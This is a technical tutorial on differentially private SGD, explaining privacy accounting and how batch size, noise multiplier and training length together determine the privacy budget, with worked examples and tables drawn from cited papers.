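# Learning rate, batch size and the privacy budget in DP-SGD

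## How DP-SGD trains a model and what its privacy budget counts

DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) trains machine-learning models while limiting how much the finished model can reveal about any one item of its training data. It modifies ordinary training by capping each example's influence on each update and adding random noise to the update. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) built on earlier noisy-gradient algorithms for simpler models and gave the method the form that most software libraries still follow. Users must choose the noise settings as well as the usual training settings, such as the batch size and learning rate. Some of these choices determine the strength of the privacy guarantee, while others affect only the quality of the model.

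### Ordinary SGD

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures the model's error on the training examples. The gradient for a single example is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. At each step, SGD picks a random batch of examples, averages their gradients and subtracts η times that average from the parameters, where η is the learning rate. An epoch is one pass over the N training examples, which takes N/B steps with batches of size B. For example, 60,000 images in batches of 600 give 100 steps per epoch.

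Nothing here stops one odd example from having a very large gradient and leaving a recognisable mark on the parameters.

### What ε means for one person

Differential privacy, in the description of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. It does this by comparing two training runs, one on a dataset D that contains a given record and one on a dataset D′ that lacks it but is otherwise identical. Training involves randomness, so each dataset leads to a probability distribution over possible models. A training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets, taken in either order, and every set S of possible outputs,

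P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If we ignore δ, taking part can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely at ε = 0.1. The limit rises to a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

These factors are easier to judge as limits on membership inference, in which an attacker with the trained model tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) expresses the guarantee as a limit on the attacker's true-positive rate, which is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of members. At ε = 8, the formula places no limit on that attacker, but one who wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 non-members can correctly flag at most about 30% of members.

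A single (ε, δ) pair is also an incomplete description, because every DP-SGD run satisfies a curve of such pairs. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) argues for reporting more of that curve. For one DP-SGD run plotted in the paper, the full curve limits the true-positive rate to at most 61% when the false-positive rate is 10%.

The δ term allows a small exception to the e^ε limit. The usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/N. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) explain why in *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide for practitioners, using a worst case in which an algorithm that reveals each record outright with probability δ exposes δN records on average. Abadi and colleagues used δ = 10⁻⁵ on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, so δN was 0.6, which is below one but not well below it. In practice, the Gaussian noise of DP-SGD does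 not fail this way, because a looser limit still holds when the ε limit does not.

The guarantee protects one record, which in most DP-SGD runs is one training example rather than everything a person contributed. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that an example-level ε of 2 becomes an ε of 40 for someone who contributed 20 examples, which is much weaker protection. Guarantees can also differ in what they count as a neighbouring dataset. The common convention adds or removes one record. Another replaces one record with a different one, and for the same ε its guarantee is roughly twice as strong.

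### One step of DP-SGD

A step begins with Poisson subsampling: the program includes each of the N examples in the batch independently, with probability q = B/N. The number of examples therefore varies from step to step, and B is only its expected value. The program then computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than the clipping bound C:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).

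A clipped gradient keeps its direction and has length at most C. Non-private training often uses clipping too, but there it usually suffices to clip the average. DP-SGD has to clip before summing, because a cap on the average would say little about any single example's share in it. The program next adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise Z with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, divides by the expected batch size and takes the step:

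g̃ = (Σ ḡᵢ + Z) / B,  θ_new = θ_old − η·g̃.

Suppose a model has two parameters, currently (1, −0.5), and the dataset has 400 examples. With q = 0.01, the expected batch size is 4, but this draw yields three examples. Let C = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.5.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (−1.2, 1.6) | 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

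The clipped gradients sum to (0.3, 1.2). Suppose the noise is (0.5, −0.4), which makes the noisy sum (0.8, 0.8). Dividing by 4 gives (0.2, 0.2), multiplying by η gives (0.1, 0.1), and the parameters move to (0.9, −0.6). The divisor is 4 even though only three examples were sampled, because the actual count depends on whose records are in the data. Ordinary SGD would have averaged the raw gradients to about (0.7, 1.7), with the first example dominating.

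The noise in this toy batch is about as large as the signal. After dividing by the batch size B, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25C. The factor σ/B = 0.25 is the noise-batch ratio, which real runs reduce by using batches of hundreds or thousands of examples.

How much has the step given away about example 1? Imagine an attacker who knows the other two gradients and sees the noisy sum (0.8, 0.8). With example 1 in the batch, the noise is centred on (0.3, 1.2); without it, on (−0.3, 0.4). The two centres lie exactly C = 1 apart, and the Gaussian formula makes the observed value about 1.6 times as likely under the first as under the second. The natural logarithm of that ratio, here 0.48, is the privacy loss of this particular output. A different draw of noise would have produced a different loss, possibly a negative one that points the attacker to the wrong answer. Steinke (2022), in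 *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that with Gaussian noise the privacy loss itself follows a normal distribution, with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, where

ρ = Δ² / 2s².

Here Δ is how far one record shifts the sum, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. In the example, ρ = 0.5. DP-SGD needs a δ because a normal distribution has no upper limit, so no finite ε covers every possible draw.

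### From one step to a whole run

The attacker in that calculation knew that example 1, if it was in the dataset at all, was in this batch. In a real run the attacker does not know this. Under Poisson subsampling with q = 0.01, the record sits out 99 steps in 100 on average. Averaging over the two possibilities brings the likelihood ratio down from 1.6 to 0.99 + 0.01 × 1.6, or about 1.006. This is privacy amplification by subsampling. In its general form, a step that is (ε, δ)-private for the examples in the batch is (ε′, qδ)-private for the whole dataset, with

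ε′ = log(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

For q = 0.01, amplification reduces a per-batch ε of 1 to 0.017, a factor of about 60, but reduces an ε of 5 only to 0.91. It helps much less when steps have little noise than when they are already fairly private.

A training run takes thousands of steps, and the same record can appear in many of them. Composition theorems describe how the privacy losses accumulate. The simplest adds up the ε values, so 100 steps at ε = 0.1 each give a total ε of 10. That sum is pessimistic because it assumes the worst outcome at every step, whereas actual losses vary and partly cancel. The advanced composition theorem accounts for this cancellation and gives a total ε of about 5.8 for the same 100 steps, but it adds a δ of 10⁻⁶. For many small steps, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

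A privacy accountant is a program that carries out this calculation for a specific run. Modern accountants give tighter bounds than the theorems above because they track the distribution of the privacy loss through all the steps and convert it to an (ε, δ) pair only at the end. Abadi and colleagues built the first one for deep learning, the moments accountant. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, it gave ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. At 40,000 steps, the two figures were 2.55 and 24.22. The noise and the trained model were the same in both calculations, so the lower ε came entirely from a better proof.

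Later accountants have tightened the figures further. For a million examples, an expected batch of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Ponomareva and colleagues report that one epoch gives ε = 1.2 under an accountant based on Rényi divergence, as the moments accountant is, and 0.59 under one that tracks the full privacy-loss distribution. After 100 epochs the two values are closer, at 4.95 and 4.62. An accountant's ε is thus an upper bound on the privacy loss for a given definition of neighbouring datasets. *Beyond Membership* (2025) points out that this bound is not always tight. Comparing two runs by their ε makes sense only if the same kind of accountant produced both values.

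### Which settings the accountant uses

An accountant needs the sampling rate q, the number of steps T, the noise multiplier σ and the target δ. Many programs ask for B, N and the number of epochs E instead and derive q = B/N and T = E/q from them. The accounting procedure in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) is a current example: besides σ, N, B, E and δ, it takes two settings that control numerical precision, and it returns ε. As Morsbach, Reubold and Strufe (2024), in *R+R*, a replication study of DP-SGD's settings, note, anyone can run the calculation before training starts. More epochs or a larger batch raise ε, while more noise or more data lower it. Up to constants, and within the range where the theory applies, ε grows as

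q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / σ.

The clipping bound C, the learning rate η and the architecture of the model are all missing from this expression.

The reason for C is short. Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example shifts the sum by at most C, so Δ = C in the formula for ρ. The noise has standard deviation s = σC. Substituting both gives

ρ = C² / 2(σC)² = 1 / 2σ²,

and C has cancelled. In the worked example, doubling C to 2 would let example 1 contribute (1.2, 1.6), twice as much as before, but it would also double the noise. *Lap2* (2026) describes the same separation in terms of procedure: the accounting comes first, and only then does DP-SGD scale the noise variance by C².

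The cancellation holds only if the noise scales with C and σ is the noise multiplier, meaning the noise's standard deviation divided by C. Some papers use σ for the standard deviation itself. A run with C = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 0.5 has a noise multiplier of 5, so entering 0.5 into an accountant would give a badly wrong answer. The privacy guarantee also depends on how C is chosen. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (2026) changes C from step to step without using more of the privacy budget, but it bases the changes only on noisy outputs that the run has already released, not on raw gradient lengths, which are private data. Abadi and colleagues suggested setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. By this standard, the guarantee doesn't cover that method unless the lengths come from public data or the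 privacy budget accounts for measuring them.

Multiplying by the learning rate η does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because DP-SGD does it after adding the noise. Anyone with the noisy gradient g̃ and the current parameters could compute the update without seeing the training data. This makes the step post-processing, which means a computation that uses only the output of a private algorithm and does not go back to the data. Post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee, so dividing by B is harmless too.

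A learning rate η that is too high can ruin the model, but it does not change the privacy bound, even though η affects where the next step computes its gradients. In the adaptive version of the composition theorem, which Steinke proves, each step may depend in any way on the earlier outputs, provided that it would meet its own privacy bound whatever those outputs had been. Clipping guarantees this by limiting every gradient's norm to C at any parameter values. Some analyses do give η a role, under extra assumptions such as a convex loss and an attacker who sees only the final model. The reasoning here also assumes that nobody chose η by trying several values on the private data, since each trial uses that data too.

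The privacy budget does not depend on the network's architecture, because clipping limits the length of each gradient whatever network produced it. However, each example must have its own gradient. Batch normalisation, a common layer, prevents this by rescaling each example using statistics of the whole batch, so a DP-SGD run has to replace it or account for it separately.

The same reasoning applies to other optimisers, such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter using running averages of past gradients and their squares. DP-Adam uses the clipped and noised gradient in place of the true one. Everything Adam does with that gradient is post-processing, so DP-Adam and DP-SGD with the same q, T, σ and δ have the same ε.

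### Fixing the noise or fixing the budget

One way to use an accountant is to choose σ, the batch size and the number of steps, and then compute ε. Abadi and colleagues did this when they compared settings on MNIST. They fixed σ and trained until the next step would have exceeded (ε, δ) = (2, 10⁻⁵), so runs with more noise could train for more epochs. The other way is to choose ε, the batch size and the number of epochs, and have the program search for the σ that reaches that ε exactly at the last step. The search is easy because ε falls steadily as σ rises. Morsbach and colleagues describe this second way as the usual practice.

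If σ is fixed, a larger batch increases ε. If ε is fixed instead, the program raises σ to compensate for the larger batch, so a comparison of two batch sizes is also a comparison of two noise levels. Changing the learning rate η affects neither σ nor ε, so two runs that differ only in η have the same ε even if one of them has learned nothing.

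## Calculating the privacy cost of a batch size

Published statements about how batch size affects the use of the privacy budget contradict each other. Morsbach and colleagues write that a larger batch uses more of the budget because large batches gain less from subsampling, while van der Veen and colleagues claim that large batches use less. Both can be right, depending on what each comparison keeps fixed. Changing the batch size B always changes the sampling rate q = B/N, and it may also change the number of steps T and the noise multiplier σ.

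### A formula for hand calculation

An accountant can settle any particular case, but a formula makes the pattern easier to see. The usual one gives the Gaussian privacy parameter μ, the summary that *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* recommends for published guarantees. A run has parameter μ if working out whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as the following task: given one number, decide whether it came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. At μ = 0 the task is impossible, and at μ = 4 it is easy. For DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling,

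μ ≈ q · √(T · (exp(1/σ²) − 1)).

The approximation goes back to *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019). If a record in the dataset were certain to be in the batch at a given step, the attacker would compare how likely the noisy sum is with the record and without it. When the record is absent from the dataset, this likelihood ratio has mean 1 and variance exp(1/σ²) − 1. Subsampling moves a ratio of r closer to 1, to 1 + q(r − 1), as when 1.6 became 1.006 in the earlier example. This multiplies the variance by q². When q is small, the privacy loss of the step, which is the logarithm of the new ratio, is close to q(r − 1) and has nearly the same variance. Adding the variances of the T steps and taking the square root gives μ.

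Finally, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many small random privacy losses is close to normally distributed. The privacy loss of a single release with Gaussian noise is also normally distributed, so the whole run reveals about as much as one Gaussian release with parameter μ.

For large σ the formula becomes simpler still, because exp(1/σ²) − 1 is then close to 1/σ². At σ = 4 the two are 0.0645 and 0.0625. At σ = 1 they are already well apart, at 1.72 and 1, and at σ = 0.5 they are 53.6 and 4. Where the simplification holds,

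μ ≈ q√T / σ.

### Four ways to compare two batch sizes

Someone who enlarges the batch has to choose whether to fix the number of epochs E or the number of steps T, and whether to fix the noise σ or the noise-batch ratio σ/B. Since T = EN/B, a larger batch means fewer steps if E is fixed and more passes over the data if T is fixed. If σ is fixed, DP-SGD adds the same noise to a sum over more examples, so the averaged gradient is less noisy. If σ/B is fixed, σ grows in proportion to B and the noise on the averaged gradient stays the same.

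Substituting these choices into μ ≈ q√T/σ gives four different answers:

- With σ and the epochs fixed, μ ≈ √(EB/N)/σ, which grows as √B.
- With σ and the steps fixed, μ ≈ B√T/(Nσ), which grows as B.
- With σ/B and the epochs fixed, μ ≈ √(E/(NB)) / (σ/B), which falls as 1/√B.
- With σ/B and the steps fixed, μ ≈ √T / (N · σ/B), which does not depend on B.

Training on N = 50,000 examples for ten epochs with a batch size of 500 gives q = 0.01 and T = 1,000. With σ = 1, the full formula gives μ = 0.01 × √(1,000 × 1.718), or about 0.41. Raising the batch size to 5,000 increases q to 0.1.

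| Kept fixed | B | σ | Steps | Epochs | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| σ and epochs | 5,000 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1.31 | 6.0 |
| σ and steps | 5,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 4.15 | 25.6 |
| σ/B and epochs | 5,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| σ/B and steps | 5,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.32 | 1.2 |

The same tenfold increase in batch size can thus raise ε from 1.6 to about 26, which is hardly a guarantee, or lower it to 0.34. The drawback of the lower value, which the table does not show, is that the run with σ = 10 and ten epochs makes only 100 updates, each with as much noise as one of the 1,000 updates in the original run.

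With σ/B and the number of steps fixed, μ falls from 0.41 to 0.32, although the simplified formula gives 0.32 for both batch sizes. The formula is accurate at σ = 10 but not at the original run's σ = 1, where exp(1/σ²) − 1 is 1.72 and the formula uses 1. The same correction explains why μ drops to 0.10 at fixed epochs, when the 1/√B rule alone would give 0.13.

The last column comes from the standard conversion between μ and an (ε, δ) pair,

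δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A spreadsheet can solve it for ε once δ is chosen. ε rises faster than μ does. Between the starting point and the run with the same σ and the same number of steps, μ grows tenfold and ε almost sixteenfold.

### Keeping the budget fixed

The formula can also estimate the σ needed for a chosen budget. Solving it for σ at fixed epochs gives

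σ ≈ 1 / √(ln(1 + μ²N/(EB))).

Training for ten epochs with a batch size of 500 and σ = 1 gives μ ≈ 0.41. To keep μ at that value, a batch size of 1,000 needs σ ≈ 1.27, and a batch size of 5,000 needs σ ≈ 2.51. Compared with the batch size of 500, the batch size of 5,000 adds two and a half times as much noise to the sum but divides it by ten times as many examples. The noise-batch ratio therefore falls from 0.002 to 0.0005, a factor of four, for the same μ.

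A larger batch uses more of the privacy budget at a given σ, as Morsbach and colleagues write. It also allows a less noisy averaged gradient at a given ε, because the noise the program adds to compensate for the higher sampling rate grows more slowly than the batch.

Most of this gain comes from taking fewer steps. If the run with batches of 5,000 kept all 1,000 steps, it would need σ ≈ 7.66 to stay at μ = 0.41, and σ/B would fall only from 0.002 to 0.0015, with ten times the computation. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky et al., 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a theoretical bound. The noise it requires on the averaged gradient does not depend on the batch size at a fixed number of steps, and at a fixed number of epochs it falls only because there are fewer steps. *Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) proves the underlying relation, that σ becomes proportional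 to q in the limit of many steps.

### Where the approximation errs

The central limit theorem approximation needs many training steps to be accurate. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes it as nearly exact as the number of steps T grows, and *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* justifies it by noting that training typically takes at least tens of thousands of steps. Private runs with large batches often take far fewer steps, and the formula then tends to underestimate ε.

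In the previous section's million-example run from Ponomareva and colleagues, the formula underestimates ε, but by less as training continues. After one epoch, or 200 steps, it gives ε = 0.37, against 0.59 from the tighter accountant. After 100 epochs the two values are 4.48 and 4.62, and the error has fallen from more than a third to 3%. The worked example's starting point has 1,000 steps, so its ε of 1.6 is probably somewhat low as well.

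The formula can also overestimate μ. A single step on the whole dataset with q = 1 and σ = 1 is one plain Gaussian release, for which μ is exactly 1/σ = 1, but the formula gives 1.31 because it assumes that q is small. Since it can err in either direction, the formula is an estimate and not a bound. It is good for predicting the effect of changing the batch size, but the ε reported with a released model should come from a privacy accountant.

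### Accountant values for six batch sizes

Published accountant values show how well the pattern holds in realistic runs. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor, 2026) lists the noise multiplier σ needed for ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ after 50 epochs. The paper is about a different optimiser, but that optimiser only post-processes the noisy gradient, so the values also apply to DP-SGD. The table gives the paper's σ and step counts for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training images. The last two columns are calculated from them.

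| Batch size B | Steps | σ for ε = 4 | σ/B | μ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 9,750 | 0.85 | 0.0033 | 0.87 |
| 512 | 4,850 | 1.04 | 0.0020 | 0.88 |
| 1,024 | 2,400 | 1.32 | 0.0013 | 0.88 |
| 2,048 | 1,200 | 1.74 | 0.00085 | 0.89 |
| 4,096 | 600 | 2.35 | 0.00057 | 0.89 |
| 8,192 | 300 | 3.25 | 0.00040 | 0.89 |

Every row has the same ε, so an exact formula would give the same μ in every row. The computed values are nearly constant, staying between 0.87 and 0.89 while the batch size grows 32-fold. They are all slightly low, since ε = 4 at this δ corresponds to μ ≈ 0.925. Using the formula in place of the accountant would give an ε of 3.75 for the smallest batch and 3.85 for the largest.

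The values in the σ column follow the square-root rule more closely as the batch size grows. For large σ, doubling the batch at fixed ε and fixed epochs should multiply σ by √2, or about 1.41. The first doubling in the table multiplies σ by only 1.22, and the last by 1.38. Across the whole range, σ rises by a factor of 3.8, compared with 5.7 under the square-root rule, and σ/B falls by a factor of 8.4.

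Shanmugam and colleagues' values for other datasets confirm that the calculation does not depend on the images themselves. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and its σ values are identical. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 images, twice as many as CIFAR-10. Its σ at B = 512 is 0.85, the same as CIFAR-10's at B = 256, and the values further down the table match in the same way because doubling both B and N leaves q and T unchanged. At the same batch size, the larger dataset needs less noise, with σ at B = 4,096 being 1.74 for Tiny-ImageNet and 2.35 for CIFAR-10.

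The σ needed for a given ε also depends on the accountant. In the paper's measurements on a network with 2.7 million parameters, σ runs from 0.88 at B = 256 to 2.49 at B = 4,096, which is 4 to 6% above the table's values for the same ε. The difference is probably because, according to the paper, the noise in its training runs was calibrated with Rényi accounting, while the longer list came from a newer and tighter accountant.

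In the same measurements, with C = 1, the noise vector in the averaged gradient had length 5.71 at B = 256 and 1.01 at B = 4,096. The noise therefore shrank by a factor of 5.7 as the batch grew 16-fold. It would have shrunk by a factor of 16 if σ had stayed constant, and by a factor of 4 if σ had followed the square-root rule.

### Two regimes of noise against batch size

The amount by which a larger batch reduces gradient noise at fixed ε therefore depends on σ. Gaponov and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In runs with many epochs and σ above roughly 1, σ grows as √B, so the noise on the averaged gradient falls as 1/√B. In runs with few epochs and σ below roughly 1, σ barely changes with the batch size, so that noise falls almost as fast as 1/B.

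They used a Rényi accountant to compute σ at ε = 8 and δ = 1/(2N) for training on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs and for training a language model of 30 million parameters for one epoch on about 586,000 text sequences. Each sequence had 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) and counted as one record.

| Task | Batch size B | Steps | σ for ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80 epochs | 64 | 62,500 | 0.58 |
| | 1,024 | 3,906 | 1.07 |
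| | 10,000 | 400 | 2.70 |
| | 25,000 | 160 | 4.14 |
| Language model, 1 epoch | 128 | 4,578 | 0.40 |
| | 1,024 | 572 | 0.46 |
| | 4,096 | 143 | 0.52 |
| | 16,384 | 36 | 0.60 |

For the language model, increasing the batch size 128-fold raises σ by only 50%, so the noise on the averaged gradient falls 85-fold. On CIFAR-10, increasing the batch size from 1,024 to 10,000 multiplies σ by 2.5 and cuts that noise about fourfold, much as in the worked example.

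Gaponov and colleagues also express the result as an exponent. An exponent of 1 would mean that the noise on the averaged gradient is inversely proportional to the batch size, and 0.5 that it is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. As the batch grows, the exponent drops from 0.87 to 0.53 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.95 to 0.88 for the language model. So the two regimes are ends of a range, and a single task can move from one towards the other.

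The expression for σ at fixed μ shows why. When EB/N is small compared with μ², σ depends on B through a logarithm, so even a large change in B changes σ very little. At small σ, exp(1/σ²) is so steep that a slight increase in noise offsets a much higher sampling rate. When EB/N is large, the logarithm is nearly linear and the square-root rule applies.

The formula explains the shape of this regime but gives inaccurate values of ε. For the language model with batches of 128, it would give an ε of about 1.5, where the accountant gives 8. At a batch size of 16,384, it would give about 3. The Rényi accountant is not perfectly tight, but most of the gap comes from the formula's error. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which requires a sum of many small terms. In a single epoch, however, each sequence enters about one batch on average, and with σ = 0.4 that one appearance can produce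 nearly all of the privacy loss. An accountant is therefore the better choice for runs with σ below about 1 and only a few epochs.

### A sweep in which ε rises with the batch size

Experiments that do not recompute σ can make small batches look better for privacy. *AdaDPIGU* (Zhang and Xie, 2025) proposes a variant of DP-SGD that updates only the more important parameters, and tests it on the MNIST digits with batch sizes from 500 to 1,500 and learning rates from 0.01 to 0.2. Training with batches of 500 to 700 took the longest and ended with the lowest ε, while training with batches of 1,300 to 1,500 was faster and ended with the highest. For batches of about 900 to 1,100, ε was typically between 3.7 and 4.2, with accuracy above 98.75%.

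Zhang and Xie do not say how they set σ in this sweep. The reported ε varies between runs, so σ evidently did not rise to offset the larger batches, as it would have if a program had chosen it for a target ε. The numbers also fit a fixed σ and a fixed number of epochs. Under those settings, raising the batch size from 900 to 1,100 should multiply μ by √(1,100/900), an increase of about 11%. Starting from ε = 3.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives an ε of about 4.15, close to the upper end of the reported range.

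Zhang and Xie conclude from these results that moderate batch sizes offer a good balance between privacy, accuracy and training time. The sweep is weak support for that conclusion, because each batch size had a different ε. Over the same number of epochs, raising σ by at most about 22% would have given a batch of 1,500 the same ε as a batch of 1,000, and the larger batch's averaged gradient would still have had less noise. The sweep doesn't show whether the larger batch would also have been more accurate at that ε.

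### Questions to ask of a claim about batch size

The effect of batch size on the privacy budget depends on how the noise level σ was set. Claims that large batches use more of the budget normally assume the same σ for every batch size, while claims that they use less assume that σ grew with the batch. If a program recomputed σ to meet a target ε, batch size had no effect on how much of the budget was used, and any difference between the runs is in accuracy.

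Training length matters just as much. In the worked example with σ = 1, ε was either 6 or 26, depending on whether the number of steps or epochs was held fixed. When a paper gives training length in steps, readers can miss a large change in the number of passes over the data, so E = TB/N is worth computing for each run. Dataset size N also matters, because a batch of 4,096 is 8% of CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of the 586,000 text sequences.

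Papers also define σ differently, so its meaning needs to be checked. Gaponov and colleagues use σ_DP for the noise on the averaged gradient, which is σ/B in the notation used here, so a fixed σ_DP means a noise multiplier that grows with the batch size. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* measures noise in units of 2C, twice the clipping bound, because its guarantee covers replacing a record, which can shift the sum by that much. Its σ = 1 is therefore a noise multiplier of 2. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, apply the learning rate to the noisy sum without dividing by B. In such code, a larger batch also makes the update larger unless the user lowers the learning rate, so a change in accuracy may be unrelated to privacy noise.

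The two runs are comparable only if they use the same δ, definition of neighbouring datasets and accountant. In the one-epoch example from Ponomareva and colleagues, the accountants' results differ by a factor of two. At σ = 1 and a fixed number of epochs, a reader could mistake that difference for the effect of a batch several times smaller.

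## Choosing a batch size for a fixed privacy budget

When σ is set to meet a target ε, the batch size affects only accuracy and the amount of computation. Published recommendations range from 32 examples to more than a million. Much of the disagreement arises because studies differ in what they held fixed besides ε: the number of steps, the number of epochs, the total computation or nothing else.

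### Sampling noise and privacy noise

A DP-SGD update is noisy for two reasons: the batch is a random sample of the data, and the program adds Gaussian noise. *Subsampling is not Magic* separates the two. Set C = 1 and divide the noisy sum by q instead of B, which turns it into an estimate of the gradient summed over the whole dataset. In each coordinate, the variance of that estimate is

Var(batch sum)/q² + (σ/q)².

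The first term, the sampling variance, equals (1 − q)/q times the sum of the squared clipped gradient entries under Poisson subsampling. It shrinks as the batch grows and reaches zero when every batch contains every example. The second term is the variance of the privacy noise. Since q = B/N, the quantity σ/q is N times the noise-batch ratio.

A larger batch raises both q and the σ needed for a fixed (ε, δ). The paper proves that σ becomes proportional to q in the limit of many steps, so the two effects on the second term cancel in that limit.

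The proof uses a single record that adds 1 to the sum if it is in the batch. At each step, the attacker sees this contribution, which is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The output has mean q and variance q(1 − q) + σ². Keeping many steps within a fixed budget requires a large σ, with σ² growing at least in proportion to the number of steps T. The q(1 − q) term is never more than 1/4, so it becomes negligible as T grows, and the output is approximately normal with mean q and standard deviation σ. Dividing by q gives mean 1 and standard deviation σ/q, which is an ordinary Gaussian release without subsampling. Privacy then depends only on the ratio σ/q, so every batch size that meets the budget has the same σ/q.

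In that limit, and with the same number of steps for every batch size, a larger batch helps only by reducing the sampling variance. Away from the limit, it helps more. The paper used a privacy accountant to compute σ/q for a range of budgets and step counts, and the ratio always fell as q rose. It approached its limit sooner when ε was small. For a single step, the paper conjectured that σ/q falls with q unless q or ε is close to δ, and Kalinin proved this in 2024. In every case studied, less subsampling gave a better model for the same privacy, so the benefit of subsampling is that it saves computation.

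### How much of the noise comes from sampling

The theorem can explain a large gain in accuracy only if sampling noise is a sizeable share of the total noise. Calculations by Gaponov and colleagues suggest that it often isn't. The privacy noise was at least 37 to 103 times as large as the sampling noise in their CIFAR-10 runs, depending on the batch size, and at least 26 to 192 times as large in their language-model runs.

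These ratios are calculated lower bounds, not measurements from training. For a model with d parameters, the privacy noise in the averaged gradient has a typical length of σC√d/B. No clipped gradient is longer than C, so the sampling noise has a typical length of at most C/√B. The ratio of privacy noise to sampling noise is therefore at least σ√(d/B), which is about 47 for 2 million parameters, a batch of 1,024 and σ = 1.07. Variances are the squares of these lengths, so sampling contributed less than 0.1% of the total variance in the CIFAR-10 runs.

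The comparison probably understates the effect of sampling on training. Privacy noise spreads evenly over all 2 million coordinates, including many that hardly affect the loss, while sampling noise lies in the directions of the gradients. The ratio of privacy noise to sampling noise also shrinks when fewer parameters are trained. Fine-tuning 50,000 parameters instead of 2 million would make it about six times smaller at the same σ and B.

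Even so, a share below 0.1% leaves little room for the theorem's explanation. Most of the practical gain from larger batches must come from a fall in the privacy noise itself, either because the run is outside the limit or because it takes fewer steps. The approximate formula for μ shows how far outside the limit a run is. Rearranged, it gives

σ/q ≈ (√T/μ) · f(σ), where f(σ) = σ · √(exp(1/σ²) − 1).

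The first factor is the limit from the theorem and does not depend on the batch size. The second is the factor by which the actual noise exceeds that limit.

| Noise multiplier σ | Noise relative to the limit, f(σ) |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 1.31 |
| 1.5 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 1.02 |

Using larger batches for the same number of steps could cut the privacy noise by more than half in a run with σ = 0.6, but by at most about 7% in a run that already has σ = 2.

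### With a fixed number of steps

Early large-scale experiments fixed the number of steps, so computation grew with the batch size. In *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (2021), Anil, Ghazi and colleagues trained BERT-Large, a language model that learns to fill in masked words, with batches of up to about 2 million examples. Models trained with the largest batches were the most accurate, predicting 60.5% of masked words correctly at ε = 5.36, compared with about 70% for models trained without privacy.

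When the number of steps is fixed, increasing the batch size doesn't reduce accuracy, but it requires more computation. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore advise plotting the noise in the averaged gradient against the batch size and choosing the smallest batch at which the curve has nearly levelled off. In the table above, that happens at a σ of around 2.

### When training length is free to vary

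In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) trained a 16-layer image classifier from scratch on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8, with batch sizes from 256 to 16,384. They retuned the learning rate η and the noise multiplier σ for each batch size. Tuning σ also set the length of the run, because a higher σ allows more steps at a given ε and batch size. Validation accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points as the batch grew. In training without privacy, a larger batch over the same number of epochs usually leaves test accuracy unchanged or lowers it.

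For a batch of 4,096, accuracy peaked at σ ≈ 3 and about 2,500 steps, or roughly 228 epochs. Shorter runs stopped before the model had learned enough, while longer runs needed so much noise at each step that the extra steps lowered accuracy. In ordinary training, more steps almost always raise accuracy on the training images, but here it peaked at the same point, so the decline in longer runs was not due to overfitting.

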